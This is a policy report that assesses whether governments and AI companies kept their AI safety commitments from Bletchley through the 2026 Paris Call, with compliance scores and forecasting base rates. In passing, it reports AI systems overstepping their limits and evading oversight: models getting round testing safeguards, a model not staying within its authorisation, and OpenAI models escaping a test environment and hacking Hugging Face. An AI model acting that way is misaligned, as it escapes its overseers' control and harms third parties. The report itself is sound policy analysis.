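On 12 June, just before the session, the American government put export controls on Anthropic's leading models after the company found that its newest one could overcome the best cybersecurity defences. According to Kirton, the leaders had a vigorous private discussion with the executives, but their only commitments on AI were ten on protecting children online. They did not reaffirm the 70 AI and quantum commitments from the year before. He suggests that the other leaders were waiting for the United States to decide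 its position on common G7 rules.

Evian arguably produced at least one general AI commitment. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) quotes a request that finance ministers and central bank governors "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, including risks to the financial sector. Kirton had counted a similar instruction from Kananaskis as a commitment. It asked ministers to "explore strategic investments" in AI for public services.

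Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen compared the Evian texts with goals that Toronto analysts had written beforehand. The analysts wanted a commitment to stronger international cooperation on assessing and reducing AI risks, and gave the leaders a B for asking the finance ministers to talk and encouraging further dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. That grade is generous, and it rates only the text of the summit; it does not measure whether anyone will follow it up.

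The children's safety text contains a more testable promise. The leaders asked their ministers to meet regularly and assess progress on a set of common principles "at the latest by the end of this year".

The digital share of commitments fell at Evian mainly because the summit produced far fewer digital commitments. Evian produced about ten on anything digital, while Kananaskis had produced 70 on AI and quantum technology. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, attributes the fall largely to the high number of commitments on all subjects, but the share would have fallen sharply even if the total had stayed the same.

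### Bletchley and Seoul

The AI summits are separate from the G7 and have different participants each time. The first took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1–2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration focused on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and warned that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

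Most of the declaration describes opportunities, risks and principles, which are not commitments. Five sentences bind the signatories to future action, mainly with the verb "resolve". Two of them promise to work together and to intensify cooperation, and it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking those. The other three promise an agenda of identifying shared risks and building national policies, support for an international research network, and continued dialogue and research. On a strict reading of the test for precision, only those three pass. (The signatories also looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which doesn't count as a promise.)

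The most concrete promise governments made at Bletchley was to support a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and due before the next summit. The British chair set out this promise in a separate statement. An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

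At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued a declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement.

Two promises from Seoul were specific enough to check. In one, the leaders said only that they would "strive to promote cooperation" on safety research by nurturing networks between their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. In November 2024, ten members, including the European Union, met in San Francisco to launch such a network. It still exists but has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

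The ministers' other promise was to work on risk thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris. These are the levels of danger at which a model would be unacceptable without further safeguards. The companies that signed a parallel set of promises at Seoul were supposed to define their own thresholds. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed to use the Paris summit to define "red-lines" requiring international action.

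### The refusals in Paris and the agreement in New Delhi

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10–11 February 2025 and focused it mostly on investment, access and the environment. The final statement called for open, inclusive and ethical AI but set no risk thresholds. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British spokesperson, by contrast, said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security, TVC News reported. A refusal to sign therefore does not by itself show that a text was too demanding.

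Sources disagree about who did sign:

| Source | Signatories of the 2025 Paris statement |
|---|---|
| The Brussels Times | 58 countries |
| ThePrint | 60 countries and organisations |
| Reporters Without Borders | 62 signatories |
| Kirton | 62 countries, the European Union and the African Union |

The lower figures come from The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) and ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI* (2025), which covered the event as news. Some governments probably signed later, and the sources may treat the two unions differently. Every version lists China, India, Japan and France as signatories.

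Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed a reference to reliable information but pointed out that the signatories had not committed to concrete measures. That criticism fits the whole declaration. Hardly any of its sentences pass the five tests, because the governments mostly recognised, underlined or noted things. The clearest practical result was an observatory, run by the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use. The hosts announced it at the summit, so governments had little left to promise about it.

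India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Agreement was wider than at the previous summit, but the text was softer. The declaration dealt mainly with access to AI, skills and economic development, and it presented its main initiatives as voluntary and non-binding. It contains few commitments that an outside scorer could judge to have been broken.

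*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes the summits as "the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance". The summits have kept governments talking to each other, but after the Seoul summit the commitments on dangerous models became fewer and vaguer, even as the number of signatories grew.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

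In September 2026, 21 national leaders and the European Commission said in a joint appeal that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), but leaders can call for mandatory testing without promising to require it in their own countries.

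On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people in Paris, many of them joining by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil-society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but listed only nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI of Japan. The Canadian page describes the text as open to new endorsements, which explains the added governments but not the missing company.

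The United States did not sign, though its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Germany and Italy were also absent from both lists, so only four of the seven G7 countries had signed by 10 November.

The wording was still changing as governments published it. In the Canadian version, participants see an urgent need for results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

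Nine sentences of the Call pass the five tests, not counting the one that introduces them. Three bind only the companies. The other six bind governments, alone or together with the companies, to:

- establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks;
- reinforce technical cooperation;
- publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository;
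- ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised;
- share information and build reporting and early-warning systems;
- offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns.

This list is more substantial than Bletchley's, and some of it is easy to check, such as whether the repository exists. But none of the six promises has a deadline, and the one on safety standards depends on what each country has already adopted. If a government has set no standards for frontier models, a company may have nothing to comply with.

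Other sentences in the Call don't commit governments to anything, though they sound like promises. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage. They also recognise the value of exploring whether an international mechanism for reporting incidents would help, but they could decide it wouldn't without contradicting the text. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

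### Which promises governments have kept

The table covers nine government promises specific enough to test. The marks are this report's own judgement, not Toronto scores. They depend on whether governments delivered what they promised, and on time if there was a deadline.

| Promise | Made at | Date set | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Establish the Hiroshima AI process" for talks on generative AI | G7 Hiroshima, May 2023 | End of 2023 | Leaders published principles and a code on 30 October 2023 | Kept |
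| Support a report on the state of the science | Bletchley, November 2023 | Next summit | Interim report in May 2024; full reports in 2025 and 2026 | Kept |
| Support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety | Bletchley, November 2023 | None | Institutes formed a network in November 2024, without China | Partly kept |
| Promote cooperation through networks of safety institutes | Seoul, May 2024 | None | The same network started work and still exists | Kept |
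| Work on shared thresholds for severe risks | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris summit, February 2025 | The Paris statement set none | Not kept |
| "Launch an action plan on the use of AI in the world of work" | G7 Apulia, June 2024 | None | Labour ministers adopted one in 2024; leaders built on it at Kananaskis | Kept |
| Deliver "a workplan on AI and energy" | G7 Kananaskis, June 2025 | End of 2025 | Ministers issued it at their meeting of 30–31 October 2025 | Kept |
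| Assess progress on children's online safety | G7 Evian, June 2026 | End of 2026 | The deadline has not passed | Too early |
| Create a "publicly accessible shared repository" of evaluation material | Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Less than a month has passed | Too early |

The network of institutes is rated separately against two promises. It fulfils the Seoul promise, which concerned the signatories' own institutes. It gets a lower mark against the Bletchley promise of an inclusive network, because China signed that promise but is not a member.

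Five of the seven promises that can be judged were kept. All five called for a document, a discussion or a link between existing organisations, which officials can produce without a new law or restrictions on companies. The promise on thresholds, which was not kept, required governments to agree on a level of danger at which their own companies must stop or add safeguards. This failure fits the G20 results, in which promises that commit governments to more tend to score lower, but one case can't establish a pattern.

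The mark for thresholds is also the most disputable. The ministers at Seoul promised to work on thresholds, and officials and researchers continued to discuss them. A Toronto analyst could reasonably count those discussions as work in progress and give 0, the partial mark. But the ministers had tied the work to the Paris summit, which ended without any thresholds or a new date for agreeing them.

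There are few other assessments to compare with these marks. The Toronto group has scored only one of the nine promises, the Hiroshima process, and agrees that governments kept it. The ITU cites a Seoul Commitment Tracker run by civil society, but it covers the companies' promises rather than the governments'.

Toronto might have scored the energy workplan much lower than "kept" suggests. Ministers delivered it two months early, and it contains 21 further commitments. The critical minerals roadmap was just as early but scored 31%, because the leaders had promised more than a document. The workplan promise also included working with international and industry partners on "ongoing data analysis", and publishing the workplan doesn't show whether governments have done that.

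## The safety promises AI companies made at Seoul in 2024

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The commitments were more specific than anything the governments promised there. Each company agreed to publish, before the Paris summit of February 2025, a plan for managing severe risks. Each also agreed not to build or release a model if it could not reduce the model's risks to a level the company had set in advance.

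### What the companies signed

The UK government, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea, named the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, it added Nvidia, the American startup Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

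The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents. The companies promised to:

- assess the risks of their most capable models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close each model comes;
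- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds;
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can do so;
- give staff the responsibility and resources to carry this out, and report publicly on progress.

The companies also promised to publish a safety framework setting out these commitments by the Paris summit. That promise is easy to check because it has a deadline and requires a specific document. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is firmly worded, but each company chooses its own threshold for what counts as too dangerous.

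The companies may let their approaches "evolve" as the science changes, provided they publish their reasons. The text names no outside body to check on them and sets no penalty for breaking the promises.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The table matches the companies METR counted to the signatories, and uses a second METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, for the companies that fell short.

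| | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Added in February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | – | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing practices but gave no plan for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices. Twelve of the twenty companies, or 60%, complied fully. On the Toronto scale, those twelve score +1, IBM and Samsung score 0, and the six that published nothing score −1. The average is (12 − 6) ÷ 20 = +0.30, which converts to 65%.

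Between seven and nine of the original sixteen companies, or roughly half, had a finished framework by the deadline. An entry by METR dated 8 February 2025 lists eight companies with frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But xAI had only a draft, which it did not finalize until August. METR does not claim that the list is complete, so Cohere and Naver may also have published frameworks by the deadline.

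Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese signatories has published one.

More recent evidence covers fewer companies. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, grades seven of the signatories in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework more than a year after the deadline.

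### What the frameworks contain

A company could publish a framework on time and still omit much of what it had promised to include. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the Paris summit opened. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. These included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. Six original signatories also lacked a full framework, but the group did not identify the companies with F grades in its announcement. The group found the thresholds vague even at companies that had fulfilled every part of the promise.

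A later and much more detailed grading came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, marked the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- identifying risks;
- analysing them and setting limits;
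- reducing them;
- governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them.

Each criterion gets a mark from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

The table sets these scores beside three elements that METR looked for. All three correspond to parts of the Seoul promise.

| Company | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
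|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
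| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the twenty signatories (30%) had published frameworks containing all three elements, the core of what they promised. Even that figure overstates their follow-through, because METR records whether a condition is present, not how firm it is. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their passages on pausing development.

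SaferAI grades companies partly on things they never promised at Seoul, so its scores do not show whether they kept their promise. For example, a framework loses points if it does not provide for an executive risk officer. SaferAI also designed the scale to be demanding. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score only 54%, and the median score is 18%. G42's third-place result deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework.

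Some of the weaknesses bear directly on the promise. The signatories had agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because outsiders cannot measure terms such as "severe."

Several companies also measured their models' risks against those of competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Meta could argue that its own equally dangerous model was below the threshold, because the scenario was already possible without it. The Seoul text covers the risks a model poses regardless of what other companies have released.

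Graders who use broader evidence rank the companies differently. The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C−, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Zhipu published no framework but still got a D−, largely because of the Chinese rules it operates under. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which got an F, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, arguing that customers can add the controls they need and outsiders can examine the models. The objection is reasonable for some of the index's criteria, but open release did not prevent Mistral from publishing the framework it had promised.

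### Following, rewriting and ignoring the frameworks

Nobody has systematically checked whether the companies do what their frameworks require. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having carried out most of their policies, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still carrying theirs out. Anthropic's rating is based on its own survey answer. Individual cases provide better evidence than these ratings.

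Some of OpenAI's later decisions show restraint. In February 2026 it released a coding model with the safeguards that its framework requires for a "High" level of hacking ability. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that in September the company dropped the planned release of a newer model, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. The Seoul promise was meant to produce decisions like this, but a company also has commercial reasons to hold back a model that exceeds its instructions, so the promise may not have been the cause.

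xAI provides the clearest failure. Its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds. It also changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

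Google DeepMind weakened its framework too. An earlier version set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version compared the pace of research only with "historical rates". It also let the company justify a release on the grounds that it added little risk relative to competitors. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI clearly justified its changes, according to Stelling and colleagues. The Seoul text allows revisions but requires public reasons, so the lack of clear reasons is arguably a breach in itself.

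In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. It published extensive reasoning for the change, which satisfies the requirement to give reasons. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy such a model "at all", which did not depend on what other companies did. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own.

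The companies defend these changes by arguing that a pause by one developer achieves little if the others carry on. Stelling and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed a pause as an option if other leading developers, including those in China, stop under the same verifiable terms. The argument is a serious one, because a company that stops alone may lose its influence over how others build AI. But competition was just as obvious in May 2024, when the companies signed without that condition.

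Frequent policy revisions also make companies' conduct harder to judge. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, including five since February 2026. Whether Anthropic kept its word on a particular model can depend on which version was in force at the model's release.

### How companies did on their White House promises

The Seoul commitments followed a set of voluntary promises to the American government. Seven companies made those promises in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Ten of these sixteen companies also signed at Seoul, and eight of the ten have published frameworks.

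*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to attack its models in search of flaws, reported the models' limitations or paid people who found bugs. A company got a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024.

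The average score was 54%. Every answer is yes or no, so this is the share of items for which there was evidence, unlike a Toronto percentage. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 items) and Apple lowest with 13% (four items). The comparison is a little unfair to Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

In the full version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Each scored at least 66%, and their average works out to about 76%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The members also have the most to gain from a reputation for safety and the most staff to write reports, so membership itself may have made little difference.

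The companies scored lowest on security for model weights, averaging 17%. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on all three questions about this.

The weights may have been well protected despite this low score. A company may have good reasons not to publish how it guards against theft, and some signatories mostly use models that others have built. Only one of the commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish evidence. Cohere, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero on this item, yet a year later METR found measures to protect weights in all three companies' frameworks. Those frameworks describe intended protections, and outsiders still can't tell how well those protections work.

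Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what would count as fulfilling them, fit each company's business and give the public a way to check compliance. The Seoul text improved on the first point by requiring a named document by a set date, but it did little about the other two. All twenty signatories made the same promises, although some build far less capable models than others.

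### When publication became a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework with measurable risk levels. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Mistral could therefore comply with European law by giving its framework to the AI Office and still break its Seoul promise to publish one.

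California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is closer to the Seoul text. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risks. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and New York generally allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

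These laws make later publication weak evidence that voluntary promises work. If a signatory with no framework at the end of 2025 publishes one in March 2026, a simple count would record the Seoul promise as kept, 13 months late, but the threat of a fine would be a better explanation. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. METR's count of twelve also came after the European duties had begun and California's governor had signed SB 53.

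The frameworks that companies published by February 2025 are better evidence of the promise's effect, though the EU had already adopted its AI Act by then and companies could anticipate its requirements. Some frameworks also did not result from the Seoul promise. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and the UK government acknowledged in its announcement that some signatories might already have frameworks. The promise probably mattered most for companies such as Meta, which published its first framework in the week before the Paris summit, timing that is hard to explain without the deadline.

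In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework required by SB 53, in which it undertook to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of human control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied and pointed to evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework. Those evaluations covered hacking but had no category for loss of control, so the reply does not answer the complaint on that danger. It is less certain whether the omission broke the law, since Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

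### Did the promises prepare the ground for law?

Even a promise that companies keep badly could be useful if lawmakers can build on it. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report promised at Bletchley, took roughly this view in May 2024. He welcomed the companies' promises but said that formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

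California's law fits this account well. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and the government checks their claims. Lawmakers could hardly have chosen that approach if no company had written a framework. The frameworks also made it harder for companies to argue that the task was impossible. But the first ones predate Seoul, so the summit deserves only part of the credit.

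Not all the companies welcomed turning their promises into law. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but after its own models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it asked California in August 2026 to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The incident seems to have changed the company's position more than its Seoul promise did.

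Building the law on company-written frameworks could also reward the vague wording that made the voluntary promises so hard to check, unless regulators set minimum standards for what a framework must contain. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are." A company that commits to a precise threshold risks a fine if it crosses it, while one that says it "may consider" a pause risks very little.

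## Using the record as a base rate for AI summit declarations

Governments have made only seven specific AI promises that are old enough to judge, and they kept five. Seven cases are too few for a good base rate. The thousands of scores for other G7 and G20 promises can help only if AI promises, and the governments and companies that make them, are similar enough to those earlier promises and their makers.

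### The case for borrowing

AI summit declarations and G7 commitments come from many of the same governments. All seven G7 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul leaders' declaration, and four of the nine governments on Government.nl's list of Paris Call signatories belong to the G7. Like G7 and G20 communiqués, AI declarations depend on political will and use verbs ranging from "commit" down to "recognize". The Paris Call also names the Hiroshima process, the companies' Seoul commitments and the G7's Evian meeting as groundwork, so its signatories apparently see G7 work and AI summits as parts of one effort.

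Kirton comes closest to arguing that the G7 record carries over to AI summits. He points out that the United States and Britain rejected the Paris statement in February 2025, then agreed to the G7's AI and quantum texts later that year. In his view, these governments increasingly know that they can't lead on AI alone, and they worry about competition from China. If he is right, a government's refusal to sign an AI summit declaration is no reason to ignore its G7 record.

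Rapson and Kirton built online forecasting tools, including a "Compliance Simulator" that estimates each member's chance of complying with a new G7 or G20 commitment from features the user enters. In their regressions, a digital subject raises the odds of full compliance by 130% in the G7 and 19% in the G20. For an average commitment, that would raise the chance from 62% to 79% in the G7, but only from 54% to 58% in the G20. The conversion is rough because the averages already include digital commitments. The data also end in 2021, when the Toronto group had scored only three G7 commitments on AI.

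### Reasons for doubt

The G7 record doesn't cover companies, for which the obvious reference classes are the White House promises, where evidence supported just over half of the items, and the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, which 60% of signatories kept. Both rates are below the G7's 66% for Kananaskis. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* calls the lack of any mechanism to monitor the White House promises a key design flaw. G7 governments, by contrast, know that researchers in Toronto will grade their compliance every year.

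Companies can also choose among pledges. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point American plan in September 2026. Google and Meta then stayed out of the Paris Call. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that by 4 December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed ten more principles, drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. If OpenAI commissions an outside audit next year, it will be hard to tell which pledge led to it.

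The signatories change from one AI summit to the next. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China signed at Bletchley, declined at Seoul and signed again in Paris. Governments that dislike a G7 text usually soften it and are still graded on it. At an AI summit they can decline to sign, which raises the compliance rate among the signatories. If Japan and France, the members with the lowest full-compliance rates, had refused to sign anything at Kananaskis, the others would have earned 88 full marks out of 120. The rate would have been 73% instead of 66% without any government doing more to comply.

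However, refusals don't always come from the least willing governments. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain's refusal to sign in Paris could show that it was willing to defend Bletchley's more safety-minded approach. If so, the declaration lost a signatory that might have done more than most.

No one scores AI declarations regularly. The nearest equivalent is the company index in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades general safety practices rather than compliance with each promise in a declaration. Its rankings also change quickly. Between editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the institute counted xAI as having substantially carried out its safety framework, based on xAI's own survey answer. By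 the following summer, the institute listed that work as still in progress.

AI changes faster than most subjects of G7 promises. Aid meant much the same thing in 2010 as it had at Gleneagles in 2005, so the OECD could judge after five years whether donors had kept their promise to increase it. A promise about "frontier models" soon covers systems that didn't exist when the signatories made it. Forecast questions about AI commitments should therefore have early deadlines and specify which documents or actions would count as follow-through.

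These objections count much more against using the record for companies than for governments. The G7 record is a usable starting point for estimating whether Canada or Japan will do what it promised on AI. For OpenAI or Mistral, the small record of company promises is a closer match.

### Three events, three starting points

A forecaster has to define the event before looking up a rate. The average score for the 20 Kananaskis commitments was 80%, but that is not a probability. The probability that a given member fully kept a given commitment was 66%, and the probability that all eight members did was 20%.

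The natural reference class for a G7 promise on AI is earlier G7 promises on AI. Kirton's four scores average 92%, but four scores could easily be high by luck. The usual remedy is to pull a small sample towards the average of a larger group. Here the larger group is the G7's 78% for all subjects, with the weight of ten cases:

(4 × 92% + 10 × 78%) ÷ 14 = 82%

The weight of ten is a judgement. A forecaster who thinks AI promises are unlike the others would use a smaller one:

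| Weight given to the 78% average | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 cases | 87% |
| 5 cases | 84% |
| 10 cases | 82% |
| 20 cases | 80% |

In theory, the best weight is the spread of individual scores within a subject divided by the true spread of the subjects' averages, all squared. Individual commitments' scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points at Rio and 18 at Kananaskis, while the G7's subject averages differ by about 5. That gives a weight between (15 ÷ 5)² = 9 and (18 ÷ 5)² ≈ 13. The right figure is probably a little higher, because chance accounts for part of the spread in the subject averages.

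Adding the three AI commitments scored since 2024 hardly changes the result. The seven scores average 91%, and combining them with the 78%, again weighted as ten scores, gives 83%.

The same method can estimate the probability that a given member fully keeps a commitment and the probability that all members do. If the group marked eight members each time, the seven averages imply between 46 and 48 full marks out of 56, or about 84%. Averaging that with the G7's long-run full-compliance rate of 62%, using weights of 7 and 10, gives (7 × 84% + 10 × 62%) ÷ 17 = 71% for a given member. All members fully kept two of the seven commitments, the ones on the Hiroshima process and on exploring further work on AI. With the 20% from Kananaskis as the general rate, the estimate for all members is (2 + 10 × 0.20) ÷ 17 = 24%.

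A forecaster would therefore start at a 71% chance that one G7 government will keep a commitment and a 24% chance that all of them will. The 82% is a forecast of the average score, not the chance that a particular government will keep its word.

### Eight marks that move together

Each member has a 71% chance of complying, and all eight comply 24% of the time. If their decisions were independent, all eight would comply only about 6% of the time (0.71⁸).

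The members' marks in Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's table are not independent. If each mark had an independent 66% chance of being +1 (full compliance), all eight members would get +1 on about 4% of commitments, or less than one of the 20, but they did so on four. No member fully kept the promise on a critical minerals roadmap, and the chance of that with independent marks is about 1 in 6,000.

Members' marks are correlated because all members are scored on the same text under the same guideline. An easy promise, such as continuing to work on infrastructure, raises every member's marks, while a strict guideline or an event that makes the promise harder to keep lowers them. Governments also act jointly, and the European Union's actions can count for its member states.

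The correlation between two members' full-compliance marks on the same Kananaskis commitment works out at about 0.23. To find how many independent marks would carry the same information as eight correlated ones, divide by a factor that grows with the correlation:

8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.23) = 3.1

So eight marks on one commitment carry about as much information as three independent marks, and the summit's 160 marks about as much as 60. Six governments keeping the same promise is mostly evidence that the promise was easy to keep, so it would be wrong to count six separate successes when forecasting a different promise.

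### From 71% to a range

The 71% figure describes how Toronto volunteers would probably score a G7 government about a year after the summit. A forecast about a particular AI promise needs several adjustments, and the evidence is enough to estimate the size of only some of them.

| Reason for adjusting | Possible change, in percentage points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | −12 for a date, +6 for a strong verb | G20 regression; the G7 one found neither effect |
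| Which promises the group scores | −10 to +5 | Guess |
| Lenient scoring rules | −20 to 0 | Guess |
| Time allowed | −9 for six months, 0 for a year | Interim and final marks for Kananaskis |

The adjustment for time has the strongest support. Halfway through the year after the Kananaskis summit, 58% of the scores were +1, and by the end of that year 66% were.

The average score for the AI commitments that the group scored might be higher or lower than the average for the whole list would be. The unscored commitments include easy promises, such as to "foster initiatives that promote safety and transparency", and harder ones, such as to address forced technology transfer.

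Leniency has the widest range because it depends on how the forecaster words the question. Under the Toronto rules, a government can get a full score for a handful of relevant actions. A question that requires a finished product will more often end in failure. There are exceptions, such as the minerals roadmap, but forecasters who err usually expect too much.

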